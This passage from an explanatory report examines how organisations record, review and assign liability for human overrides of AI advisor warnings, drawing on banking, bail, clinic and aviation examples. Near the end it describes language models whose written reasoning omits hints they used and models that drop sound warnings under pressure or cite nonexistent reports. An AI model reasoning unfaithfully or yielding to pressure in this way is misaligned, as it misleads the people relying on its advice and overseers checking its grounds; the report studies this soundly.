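The reason also suggests what to change. The "already handled" overrides point to information the advisor lacks. If it could see that a mechanic had replaced the bearing that morning, it would not give the warning, and 250 interruptions a year might disappear. For the "no time" group, the organisation could send the warnings earlier in the shift or have someone else handle them, since telling people to be more careful would probably do little.

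None of this works if the reasons are filler, as they often were in the Saudi hospitals. Staff may also learn to avoid answers that attract attention. If managers question everyone who writes "no time", some of the same decisions will reappear under "already handled", and the harm rate in that group will rise. A reviewer should check a few entries in each group against other evidence, such as the repair log. If the software offers 20 reasons, one or two will look bad by chance, so the organisation should check whether the pattern continues in the next quarter's records before it rewrites a rule.

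### The missing comparison

The example counts only overrides. Suppose staff heeded another 200 warnings in the same year and no harm followed. Nobody knows whether heeding those warnings prevented harm, because there might have been none even if staff had carried on.

The organisation's records would be identical whether 40 or only two of the 200 cases in which staff heeded a warning would otherwise have ended in harm. If it was 40, staff gave up 200 units to save 1,200. They were also good at telling which warnings to take seriously, since only 5 per cent of the cases in which they overrode a warning ended in harm, while 20 per cent of those in which they heeded one would have. If it was two, they gave up 200 units to save 60, and they were heeding the wrong warnings.

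The gap can also mislead the people who build the advisor. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A supplier that retrains pump software on its customers' records could make the same error. If managers always stop a pump when the vibration rises, the records contain rising vibration followed by no burst, and the retrained software may treat rising vibration as harmless.

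Three methods recover part of the missing comparison.

The first method is to keep some alerts silent, as the organisation does when it tests a new rule. After release, it can keep doing this for minor dangers to check how often a kind of warning comes true. Doing this for serious dangers would be wrong, because somebody would be watching a danger build up without telling the person who could stop it.

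The second is randomised display, in which the software randomly decides whether to show each warning. Suppose it flags 2,000 cases, shows the warning in 1,000 and hides it in the other 1,000. If 30 cases in the first group end in harm and 50 in the second, the warnings prevented about 20 harms, worth 600 units. If people lost 400 units by heeding 400 of the warnings, the net benefit was 200 units. The comparison has to include everyone who saw a warning, whether or not they heeded it. People choose which warnings to heed, so comparing only the heeded cases with the hidden ones would bring back the original problem.

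Randomising whether to show a warning is fair only when nobody knows whether the warning does more good than harm, which is why the ethics board in Philadelphia at first resisted Strom's trial. It is sensible to try this just above and just below the threshold for warning, where the expected harms and benefits are nearly equal and a wrong choice does little harm. A trial also needs many cases. The water company gets 200 warnings a year, of which ten are true. Hiding half of them would leave about five failing pumps running without a warning, and five failures are too few to measure the effect of the warnings.

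When cases are few and the dangers are serious, the company has to rely on the third method, independent case review, as in the Seoul study. The reviewers should have had no part in the decision and should not know the outcome, because of the hindsight effect that Fischhoff found. They should receive cases of overridden and heeded warnings mixed together.

Reviewers have only the record, so they can't credit a manager for something the manager saw but didn't write down. If two reviewers often differ on the same cases, as they did in Seoul, the organisation should be slow to blame the person who had to decide in ten minutes.

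### How banks track overridden ratings

Banks have had to review overrides for two decades. Many use statistical models to rate how likely each borrower is to default, and the ratings help determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. A loan officer may override a rating based on information the model didn't use, such as a company's recent loss of its biggest customer.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, included requirements for overrides in its Basel II rules of 2004. A bank that uses its own ratings to calculate its capital must have guidelines for monitoring cases where people overrule the model, leave out variables or alter its inputs. It must name who may approve overrides, identify them and track their performance separately. Someone who does not benefit from the loan must make or approve the rating,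 and the bank must renew the rating at least once a year.

Article 172 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to document each override and the person responsible, then analyse the performance of loans whose ratings were overridden, including the results for each person. In its 2017 guidelines, the European Banking Authority also tells banks to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and to act if they exceed it.

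Suppose a bank tracks overridden loans separately. Its model puts 300 companies in a grade where 2 per cent normally default within a year, and loan officers move them to a better grade where 1 per cent do. The model's grade implies six defaults and the officers' grade three. If seven companies default, the model was closer, but if only two do, the officers probably had relevant information that the model lacked. With numbers this small, one year is too short to be sure. A recession would also push up defaults whoever was right, so the bank should compare these companies with others in both grades during the same year. It should also separate upgrades from downgrades, because an officer who wants a loan approved has a motive to upgrade the borrower, and a good record on downgrades could hide a poor one on upgrades.

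Banks can check whether overrides were right more easily than hospitals can. Changing a rating usually leaves the loan in place, so the bank eventually learns whether the borrower paid. But if a downgrade leads the bank to refuse the loan, it can't find out whether the company would have repaid it.

The cap on overrides is the least useful of these rules to copy. It usefully makes a bank investigate when a model has stopped matching its staff's judgement, but if an organisation treats the cap as a limit on individuals, people near the limit may let a wrong rating stand. The rule that overrides must have their own performance figures is better suited to other AI advisors. The water company could report every quarter what share of its overridden warnings came true, next to the share the advisor predicted.

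### Judges who overruled a risk score

A court can't learn much about its overrides the way a bank does. When an American judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether that person misses a hearing or gets arrested again, but if the judge orders detention, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang worked around this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released far more of them than others.

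Researchers can get much of the missing information by comparing judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 90. Because the two groups of 100 are alike, researchers can use the lenient judge's results to learn something about the 30 extra people the strict judge would have detained. The researchers followed the trend from strict to lenient judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. They could then ask how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and had released as many people as the judge did.

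A comparison between a judge and an algorithm must hold the number of releases constant, because a judge who detains nearly everyone will have few released defendants who misbehave, even if the judge chooses poorly. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 20 of them miss court or are arrested. If the algorithm's choice of 80 would have produced 16, the judge's overrides made the selection worse.

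Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

An organisation that looked only at the average would have concluded that people should stop overruling the software, and would have lost the judgement of its best decision-makers. Measuring individuals could let it keep that judgement. It could ask the good judges what they look for, then teach the others to look for the same things or add that information to the algorithm.

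The study observed no judge who released everyone, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. The measure also omits some of what judges consider. A judge might release someone with a high risk of missing court because detention would cause a single parent to lose their home, and the study would count any missed hearing against that override without counting the benefit of keeping the home.

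Few workplaces could repeat the study, because it needed many decisions by each judge and something close to random assignment. At the water company, the most experienced manager may always get the worst shifts, and 20 overrides a year are too few to distinguish a manager who had one accident from one who had none. For individuals with few cases, an independent review of the reasons they gave will be fairer than ranking them by outcomes.

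### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds nothing wrong, yellow if it has a comment the clinician may want to look at, and red if it finds a possible serious error. A red result interrupts the clinician with a soft stop, which they have to view.

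*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom, Sarah Kiptinness and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda divided its clinicians into two groups and gave only one access to the tool. For the other group, the software checked the notes without displaying anything, and these silent alerts supplied a comparison. Doctors from outside Penda also reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and rated them for errors.

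Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. In absolute terms, about one fewer visit in every 18 had a diagnostic error, and about one fewer in every 14 had a treatment error.

The researchers also counted visits that were "left in red", meaning that the last check of the notes still produced a red warning. This is close to an override rate. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of these visits fell from between 35 and 40 per cent to about 20 per cent. In the silent group, it stayed at around 40 per cent.

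Clinicians left a serious warning unresolved in one visit in five, but comparison with the silent group shows that ordinary practice would have left about twice as many. Without that comparison, a manager might think clinicians were ignoring the tool. The rate also took time to fall, because Penda had to coach clinicians, appoint colleagues to promote the tool and track the left-in-red rate before people made full use of it. A review in the first weeks would therefore have underestimated the tool.

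The measure doesn't show how many of the remaining red warnings were correct. A clinician may have had a good reason to disagree, or may have ordered the right test without writing it down. A clinician can also clear a red warning by improving the notes without changing the patient's treatment. This weakens the error ratings too, because the outside doctors judged what was in the notes, and one of the tool's main effects was to prompt clinicians to write more.

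It is harder to improve patients' recovery through better note-taking. In the group with the tool, 3.8 per cent of patients later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference favours the tool but is small enough to be chance. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to write the study, which is another reason to want a separate test. Penda and PATH, a global health non-profit, followed the study with a randomised trial designed to measure how patients fare.

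The two measures belong together in a review. The software calculates the left-in-red rate for every visit, so a manager can see within days that people have stopped responding to warnings. The doctors' ratings are slow and expensive, but they are the only part of the study that can show whether the clinician or the warning was wrong. An organisation could track the left-in-red rate continuously and have doctors rate a sample of visits.

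### A review schedule

The water company could adopt the following schedule.

| When | Who reviews | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone restarts the equipment | An engineer outside the control room, with the power to keep it switched off | Any override that ended in harm, and any sudden change in the readings that nobody has explained |
| Every week | The analyst who tunes the warnings | New overrides and comments, missing outcomes, and precautions that people promised but did not carry out |
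| Every quarter | Two reviewers from another department | Overridden, heeded and silent warnings, mixed together and with the outcomes hidden |
| Every quarter, after the case review | The analyst, the operations director and a representative of the shift managers | The cost of overrides by reason, by warning rule and by software version |
| Every year | An engineer from outside the company | Failures that came without a warning, broken sensors, and the figures the company uses for the cost of a harm and of an interruption |

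The yearly check covers dangers that never enter the override record. If three pumps burst last year and the advisor warned about only one, the other two will not appear in any analysis of overrides. The outside engineer should start from the repair and accident reports, then check what data the advisor had at the time. This would also have a good chance of finding a fault like Titan's three dead sensors, because a sensor that records nothing while nearby sensors pick up a loud noise is easy to spot once somebody looks.

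With 200 warnings a year, the quarterly reviewers have about 50 cases and can read them all. A hospital with 100,000 overrides has to sample them, and should draw a random sample from those recorded under each common reason. If reviewers examine 100 "already handled" overrides and find ten wrong, the true share probably lies between 5 and 18 per cent, which is enough to show that it exceeds the 3.3 per cent threshold in the earlier example. If they examine only 30 and find one wrong, the true share could be between almost nothing and 17 per cent, so they can't tell whether it exceeds the threshold.

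The hospital should also review every override that ended in serious harm. It should keep those cases out of the random sample's figures unless they were drawn by chance, because cases chosen for their bad outcomes will make any group of doctors look reckless.

Each finding should lead to a change in the advisor, the training or the working rules.

| What reviewers find | What to change |
|---|---|
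| People override because they have already dealt with the danger. | The advisor: give it the missing information, or narrow the warning. |
| Warnings with a stated 12 per cent chance of harm come true 3 per cent of the time, in silent cases as well as overridden ones. | The advisor: correct its estimates, then check whether the warnings still exceed the threshold. |
| Failures occur without any warning. | The advisor: repair the sensor or add a rule, and test the rule silently. |
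| People read a clear warning and draw the wrong conclusion. | The training: practise on real cases from the record, including some in which the override was right. |
| A few people override much better than the rest. | The training: find out what they look for and teach it. If the advisor could use the same information, add it. |
| People understand the warning but have no time or no alternative. | The working rules: warn earlier, add staff, or make the work wait. |

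Reviewers should rule out a faulty advisor before they retrain managers, because training people to heed bad warnings makes the results worse. They should change one thing at a time where they can, and note the date of each change in the record. If the company narrows a warning and retrains its managers in the same week, it won't know which change reduced the harm.

At the quarterly meeting, each finding should also get a deadline and a named person responsible for the change. The next meeting should begin with any findings still open. If the operations director rejects a finding, the reason and the evidence go to the internal auditors, as they would for an overruled objection.

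The override of pump 3 would come up at the first of these meetings. The manager had written that the standby pump was in pieces. If reviewers found the same reason behind four of that summer's other overrides, they would ask the head of maintenance why mechanics were dismantling standby pumps in July, and propose overhauling them in winter, when the reservoir is full. They would have little cause to adjust the advisor or retrain the manager.

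## How liability changes what people record and ignore

If the injured technician sued the water company, lawyers for both sides would also want to read the pump 3 warning and the manager's answer to it. Staff who expect this may change what they type, which warnings they obey and whether they leave the advisor switched on.

### What a lawyer can do with an override record

In a negligence claim, the court decides whether someone took reasonable care, which depends partly on what they knew. An override record can prove that a person had been warned of a danger. Doctors who override a drug alert should prepare for a lawyer to ask whether the computer had warned them of the reaction, according to Relias Media's *Did you override an EMR's alert?* The lawyer can easily check the answer in electronic health records. The American Medical Association's *The hidden dangers of EHR pop-up fatigue*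 points out that these records log what doctors click and can log how long they spend on a page. At the water company, a lawyer could show that the objection was on the manager's screen at 16:12 and that the manager opened the readings a minute later.

The record can also help the person who overrode the warning by showing that they thought about it. In *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid*, the informatics researcher Dean Sittig explains that if a doctor's chart gives a reason for the override, a mistake looks like "more of a judgment error than simple carelessness". In *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason*, the lawyer Kenneth Rashbaum warns that if the software has no box for a reason, the doctor may have to remember it months or years later.

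A stated reason can be used against the person who gave it, though. The pump manager promised to check the bearing every four hours, but the last check was 13 hours before the casing burst. Without the promise, the technician's lawyer would have had to prove that frequent checks were necessary.

Lawyers can also compare one decision with others. If the same manager had shut down two pumps with the same vibration pattern in spring, the technician's lawyer would ask what was different in July. The company's lawyer might reply that 190 of the year's 200 warnings were false. The record could even set the defendants against each other, because the advisor calculated a 12 per cent chance of a burst but the screen didn't show it. That helps the manager and hurts whoever designed the screen.

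### The United States, England and Germany

In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other before trial. Patients' lawyers have learned to ask for audit trails, the logs of who opened or changed a medical record, according to Hinshaw's *EMR and E-Discovery Part Two*. Some systems may let a hospital switch off the audit trail. But if an organisation deliberately destroys electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to it. The jurors, who are members of the public, often decide whether the care was reasonable.

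In most larger civil claims in England, a party must disclose documents that damage its own case as well as those that support it. Judges there nearly always decide negligence claims without a jury.

German law has no general duty to hand over records to an opponent. A court can order a party to produce a document that one side has referred to, but a claimant may not know which documents exist. Patients, however, have a right to see their medical records. If a doctor failed to record a medically necessary step, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. German courts also appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

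A 2024 EU directive reduces the differences between countries' rules on claims against suppliers. It covers software, including AI, that suppliers put on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person makes a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the supplier fails to disclose it.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

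Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with an AI. Their experiment appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes it. More than 1,300 members of the public considered fictional lawsuits against radiologists. In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other a chest abnormality. In the chest case, treatment was delayed and the patient died.

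The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The first did not mention AI. In the second, both the AI and the radiologist missed the abnormality, and in the third, the AI found it but the radiologist still missed it. The other two added information about the AI's error rate.

In the brain case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. Half did so when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI found it. The radiologist made the same mistake in all three versions, so the AI's correct warning alone made the radiologist seem more to blame.

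That judgement softened when participants learned the AI's error rates. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third when they learned its false omission rate, the share of scans it calls clear that do contain a bleed. Bernstein reports that people who knew the AI made mistakes also had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

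These were summaries of invented cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. The warning was also correct in every disagreement, although a radiologist who overrules a false alarm is unlikely to end up in court.

An AI can reduce the number of cases a radiologist loses, even though Bernstein warns that missing something the AI caught could be worse for the radiologist than missing it with no AI. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 100 bleeds and every patient sues. At the study's rate, 56 would win. Now suppose an AI flags 80 of those bleeds and the radiologist heeds 60 of the warnings. Fifteen of the 20 patients whose warnings the radiologist overrode would win, as would ten of the 20 whose bleeds the AI also missed, so the total falls from 56 to 25. On these figures, the AI reduces the number of lost cases if the radiologist heeds at least about a quarter of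 its correct warnings, but a radiologist who overrides nearly all of them would lose more cases than without it.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Bernstein and other researchers then tested whether the order of the radiologist's work matters. A version of their study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 participants the brain case in which the AI correctly flagged the bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had looked first without the AI and again with it.

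The second reading did not help the fictional patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants seem to have credited the radiologist for the extra care, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. This is another reason to record people's own judgement before they see the advice. But a second reading takes time, and it is unknown whether it would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

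Tacconelli and colleagues compared how people in the United States and Germany judged a doctor's response to AI advice. Participants imagined that they were deciding a malpractice case in which an ovarian cancer patient was harmed after a doctor chose her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The analysis included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

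When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave the doctor an average of 5.45 for accepting it and 4.74 for rejecting it. The German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31, and the German public showed a smaller gap in the same direction. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly, but the sample of German physicians was too small to rule out a gap almost as large as the one for the standard dose.

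A doctor who rejected the AI's advice also departed from normal practice when the AI had recommended the standard dose, but not when it had recommended an unusual one. Overriding a warning therefore seems legally riskiest when the warning repeats an accepted rule, such as the vibration limit in a pump's maintenance manual.

The American results matched those of a study about five years old, so this pattern may be fairly stable. The exact percentages may still change. Bernstein thinks people's views of AI and human liability are changing quickly, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

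### Directors who ignore recorded warnings

Company directors face a different kind of claim. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. The shareholders must show that the directors either utterly failed to set up a reporting system or consciously failed to monitor the one they had. Both require bad faith, which is worse than carelessness. Any damages go to the company, so the technician would get nothing.

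A board can be liable for a problem that nobody reported to it. Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) describes a 2015 listeria outbreak that was linked to Blue Bell ice cream and killed three people. Managers had received reports of positive listeria tests, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for hearing about such problems. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the shareholders' claim against the board to proceed.

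At the other extreme, a board can receive years of warnings without acting in bad faith. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed the panel's bolts for a repair, had not put them back and had not recorded the removal, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026). Shareholders sued, and 95 pages of their complaint listed reports about manufacturing risks that the board had received over three years.

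Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She explained in her opinion, which is on the Delaware Courts website, that a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also be closely related to what later went wrong. Many of Boeing's reports concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, rather than violations of the law. The board also knew that workers kept wrongly certifying steps as complete, and that efforts to stop them had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn concluded that the directors did not have to intervene because managers were working on the problem.

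The decision should reassure directors who want thorough records. Zurn warned against treating detailed reports as evidence of disloyalty, quoting the defendants' remark that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." But one part of her reasoning could encourage vague reports. The board knew the aviation regulator had sent Boeing letters of investigation, but the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the letters were about. Directors who learn only that managers overrode 50 warnings last quarter may likewise be less exposed to liability than directors who learn which warnings came true.

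Neither case involved an AI advisor. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI does not change the legal standard. Directors cannot have consciously ignored a warning that never appeared, but they may act in bad faith if they ignore signs that the warning system is failing, such as a drop in alerts while whistleblower complaints increase. Under his argument, directors who knew that three of a submersible's eight acoustic sensors were dead could not rely on the absence of alarms.

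It is still unclear whether a court would treat an AI advisor's objection as a red flag. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about oversight of AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* also found no final decision. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in November accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about AI. That case is in a federal court in California and concerns Google's alleged use of creative works and voiceprints to train its models, not warnings from an AI.

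### The case against keeping override records

Recording overrides may make an organisation's decisions worse. The person who decides bears only part of the loss from obeying a false warning, but may lose a career if an override ends badly. Suppose obeying a warning causes a manager 0.1 units of personal trouble, and a harm that follows a recorded override causes them 20. The manager will obey any warning with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being true, while the company's threshold in the earlier examples was 3.3 per cent. This manager would obey even the warnings from the bad rule in those examples, only 1 per cent of which were true.

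When people obey the advisor to protect themselves, the override rate falls, which looks like success, and shutting down a pump unnecessarily rarely leads to a lawsuit. In a hospital, this obedience may lead to an unnecessary scan for one patient or delay treatment for another. The advisor may eventually make most of the decisions because people are afraid to disagree with it.

People who don't want to obey a warning can avoid receiving it. A manager can mute warnings about pump 3 on Monday, before there is any evidence of danger, and then truthfully say on Sunday that no objection appeared. A doctor can avoid a warning by ordering a drug by telephone, or by leaving an optional AI tool closed until they have signed the report. The people most worried about being blamed would then receive the fewest warnings.

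The supplier has an incentive to give too many warnings. If a customer suffers harm without a warning, the customer may blame the supplier, but a false warning mostly wastes the customer's time. Every extra warning also gives the supplier evidence that the user knew of the danger. Greenberg and Ridgely argued in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (2011) that excessive drug warnings might increase doctors' malpractice risk. Doctors develop alert fatigue and dismiss an important warning along with the rest, and the log records that they did.

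A contract can change the supplier's incentive. If the supplier must pay £29,000 for each danger the advisor misses and £1,000 for each false warning, warning saves it money only when the probability of danger exceeds 1,000 divided by 30,000, or 3.3 per cent. The company would have to check which warnings were false. It can do this for silent and overridden warnings, but often not for those it heeded.

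The record also makes it harder to judge a person fairly. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published an experiment about a city that could pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood. Of the participants who were asked before any flood, 24 per cent thought the city should pay. Of those who were told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to. An override record gives people judging after a disaster a written prediction of that exact disaster, while the many similar warnings that came to nothing are in other files or were never kept.

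These effects could leave an organisation with timid staff, an advisor that warns too often and a misleading record of both. For a low-stakes advisor, they may outweigh what the organisation learns from recording every override by name. Where people could die, having no record also does serious harm, because an injured person may be unable to prove what happened and the next manager may make the same mistake. It is better to look for a kind of record that causes less of this damage.

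### The moral crumple zone

The nearest person may also take the blame for faults in the whole system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its human operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Newspapers blamed human error, though the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. For weeks beforehand, managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a pipe that kept clogging.

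Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them alone hides the choices of designers, managers and regulators. She draws on accident histories and press coverage, so we cannot infer from her evidence how often courts make this mistake. Courts can also hold an employer liable for its employee's negligence, and the employer or its insurer then usually pays.

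Criminal cases can be harder on the individual. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although American investigators also criticised the company's safety management.

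An override record can help create a moral crumple zone by directing blame at one person for a failure that others contributed to. The sample record identifies the shift manager by staff code, but not the people who removed the 12 per cent figure from the screen, left the broken temperature sensor in place or scheduled the standby pump's overhaul for July. A reader looking for someone to blame will therefore find only the manager. The company can add the names of the people responsible for the screen, the sensor and the maintenance schedule, so that an investigator questions them too.

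Asking a more senior person to sign may only shift the blame. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. If the senior engineer has no time to read the code, signing does little more than make them responsible for the next failure.

### Recording obedience and showing error rates

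One answer to defensive obedience is to record followed warnings in as much detail as overrides. Reviewers can then see when people start heeding warnings with a 1 per cent chance of being true, which is a sign that they fear liability. But equal recording doesn't remove that fear, because overriding a warning is still legally riskier than following it. The harm from an unnecessary shutdown is usually smaller and harder to trace to one person.

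Storing the advisor's error rate with each warning would help a court judge how much trust the warning deserved at the time. The most relevant figure for an override is the share of similar warnings that were false. Someone independent of the supplier should measure this share before any accident.

This figure can also make a bad decision look excusable, because warnings can be worth heeding even when most of them are false. A juror therefore needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how often the advisor makes it.

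The company can also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest override that turns out badly. The definition of "honest" shouldn't depend on the outcome. An override could count as honest if the person opened the evidence, typed a reason that addressed the danger, and followed the escalation rule, all before any harm occurred. The pump manager would be protected for Friday's decision. The missed bearing checks would need a separate inquiry, which might find that they were the responsibility of another shift and that nobody had told that shift.

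Such a promise binds only the company. The technician can still sue, and a prosecutor can still bring charges. Staff should know this before they rely on the promise.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation separates learning from punishment more thoroughly. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

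Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who wrote them, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days and meets the FAA's other conditions.

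NASA has no power to punish pilots and no airline to defend, so pilots have less reason to write defensively when they report to it. A water company could also ask an outside body to collect confidential accounts of overrides. A manager might admit to that body that they had never looked at the graph, but would be unlikely to type this beside their staff code.

The FAA's system excludes accidents, which is when the manager would most want protection. A report about pump 3 would be protected if the casing had held, but not after it burst. The system also doesn't prevent injured people from suing. And because reporting is voluntary, the company would still need the ordinary log to calculate how often managers override warnings without reading them.

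The EU's 2014 rules apply more directly to employers. Airlines may not penalise staff for mistakes they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of a clear risk. Someone still has to decide what was obvious, probably after learning the outcome.

### Patient-safety privilege and its limits

American hospitals can keep some of their safety analysis out of court. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed specialist body. The law generally protects material the hospital prepares for this purpose from use in lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases.

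The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records that the hospital keeps separately. If a doctor overrides an alert and the chart records it, the patient's lawyer can still ask for the entry. But a later analysis of why doctors at the hospital keep overriding that alert may be protected. In principle, this lets the hospital discuss its failures candidly while the injured patient still has access to the facts.

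Courts have disagreed about where the boundary lies. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not protect adverse incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. Hospitals elsewhere therefore cannot be sure that sending a copy of a compulsory log to a patient safety organisation will make the log confidential.

England offers less protection for a company's own inquiries. After a railway worker died in a locomotive collision, his widow asked for the internal accident report, which British Rail had written both to prevent further accidents and to prepare for a lawsuit. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* in 1979, the House of Lords ordered the railway to hand it over because preparing for a lawsuit had not been the report's dominant purpose. A company that reviews its overrides mainly to improve safety may therefore have to disclose the review. Since 2023 England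 has protected material gathered by its national health safety investigators, but the High Court can still order disclosure.

If the water company operated in England, it could not promise its managers that a confidential report would never reach a court. It could keep the fixed record of each decision for investigators and have an outside body collect candid accounts and store them without names. It could also bar its disciplinary panels from reading those accounts. The outside body would destroy its notes on who gave each account after checking it, on a schedule set before any accident, unless a lawsuit was already likely.

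## Letting a language model object in its own words

The pump 3 warning was a fixed message. When the manager typed a reason for running the pump anyway, the software stored the reason but did not respond to it. An advisor built on a large language model can respond. It can accept that the manager has information it lacked, or point out that a bearing check every four hours may come too late.

Unlike a fixed alarm, a model in conversation may also drop a sound warning because the manager is annoyed, or defend an unsound one so persuasively that the manager gives in.

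The manager also needs to check the grounds for an objection, because a language model can cite a repair report that does not exist, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and examined cases where a model had used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The software should therefore attach the actual readings and documents to each objection, so that the manager can check the grounds without relying on the model's account.

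### When a reply should change the warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how far a reply should move the advisor. In terms of odds,

odds of danger after the reply = odds before × L.

L is the chance that the manager would give this reply if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the pump were safe.

The advisor put the chance of a burst at 12 per cent, or odds of 12 to 88. Suppose the manager replies that mechanics replaced the bearing that morning. If managers write this ten times as often about safe pumps as about failing ones, L is 0.1, so the odds fall to 1.2 to 88 and the probability to 1.3 per cent. That is below the company's 2 per cent threshold, so the advisor should withdraw the warning.

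If the manager instead replies, "I've run these pumps for 20 years and it'll be fine," L may be about 0.9, because experienced managers probably write much the same about pumps that later fail. The probability is still 10.9 per cent, so the warning should stand. If the manager then repeats the sentence more forcefully, L is 1 and the probability stays the same.

Nobody can measure L for every sentence. But the formula distinguishes replies that contain information from those that only apply pressure, and language models often confuse the two.

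### Models that abandon correct answers

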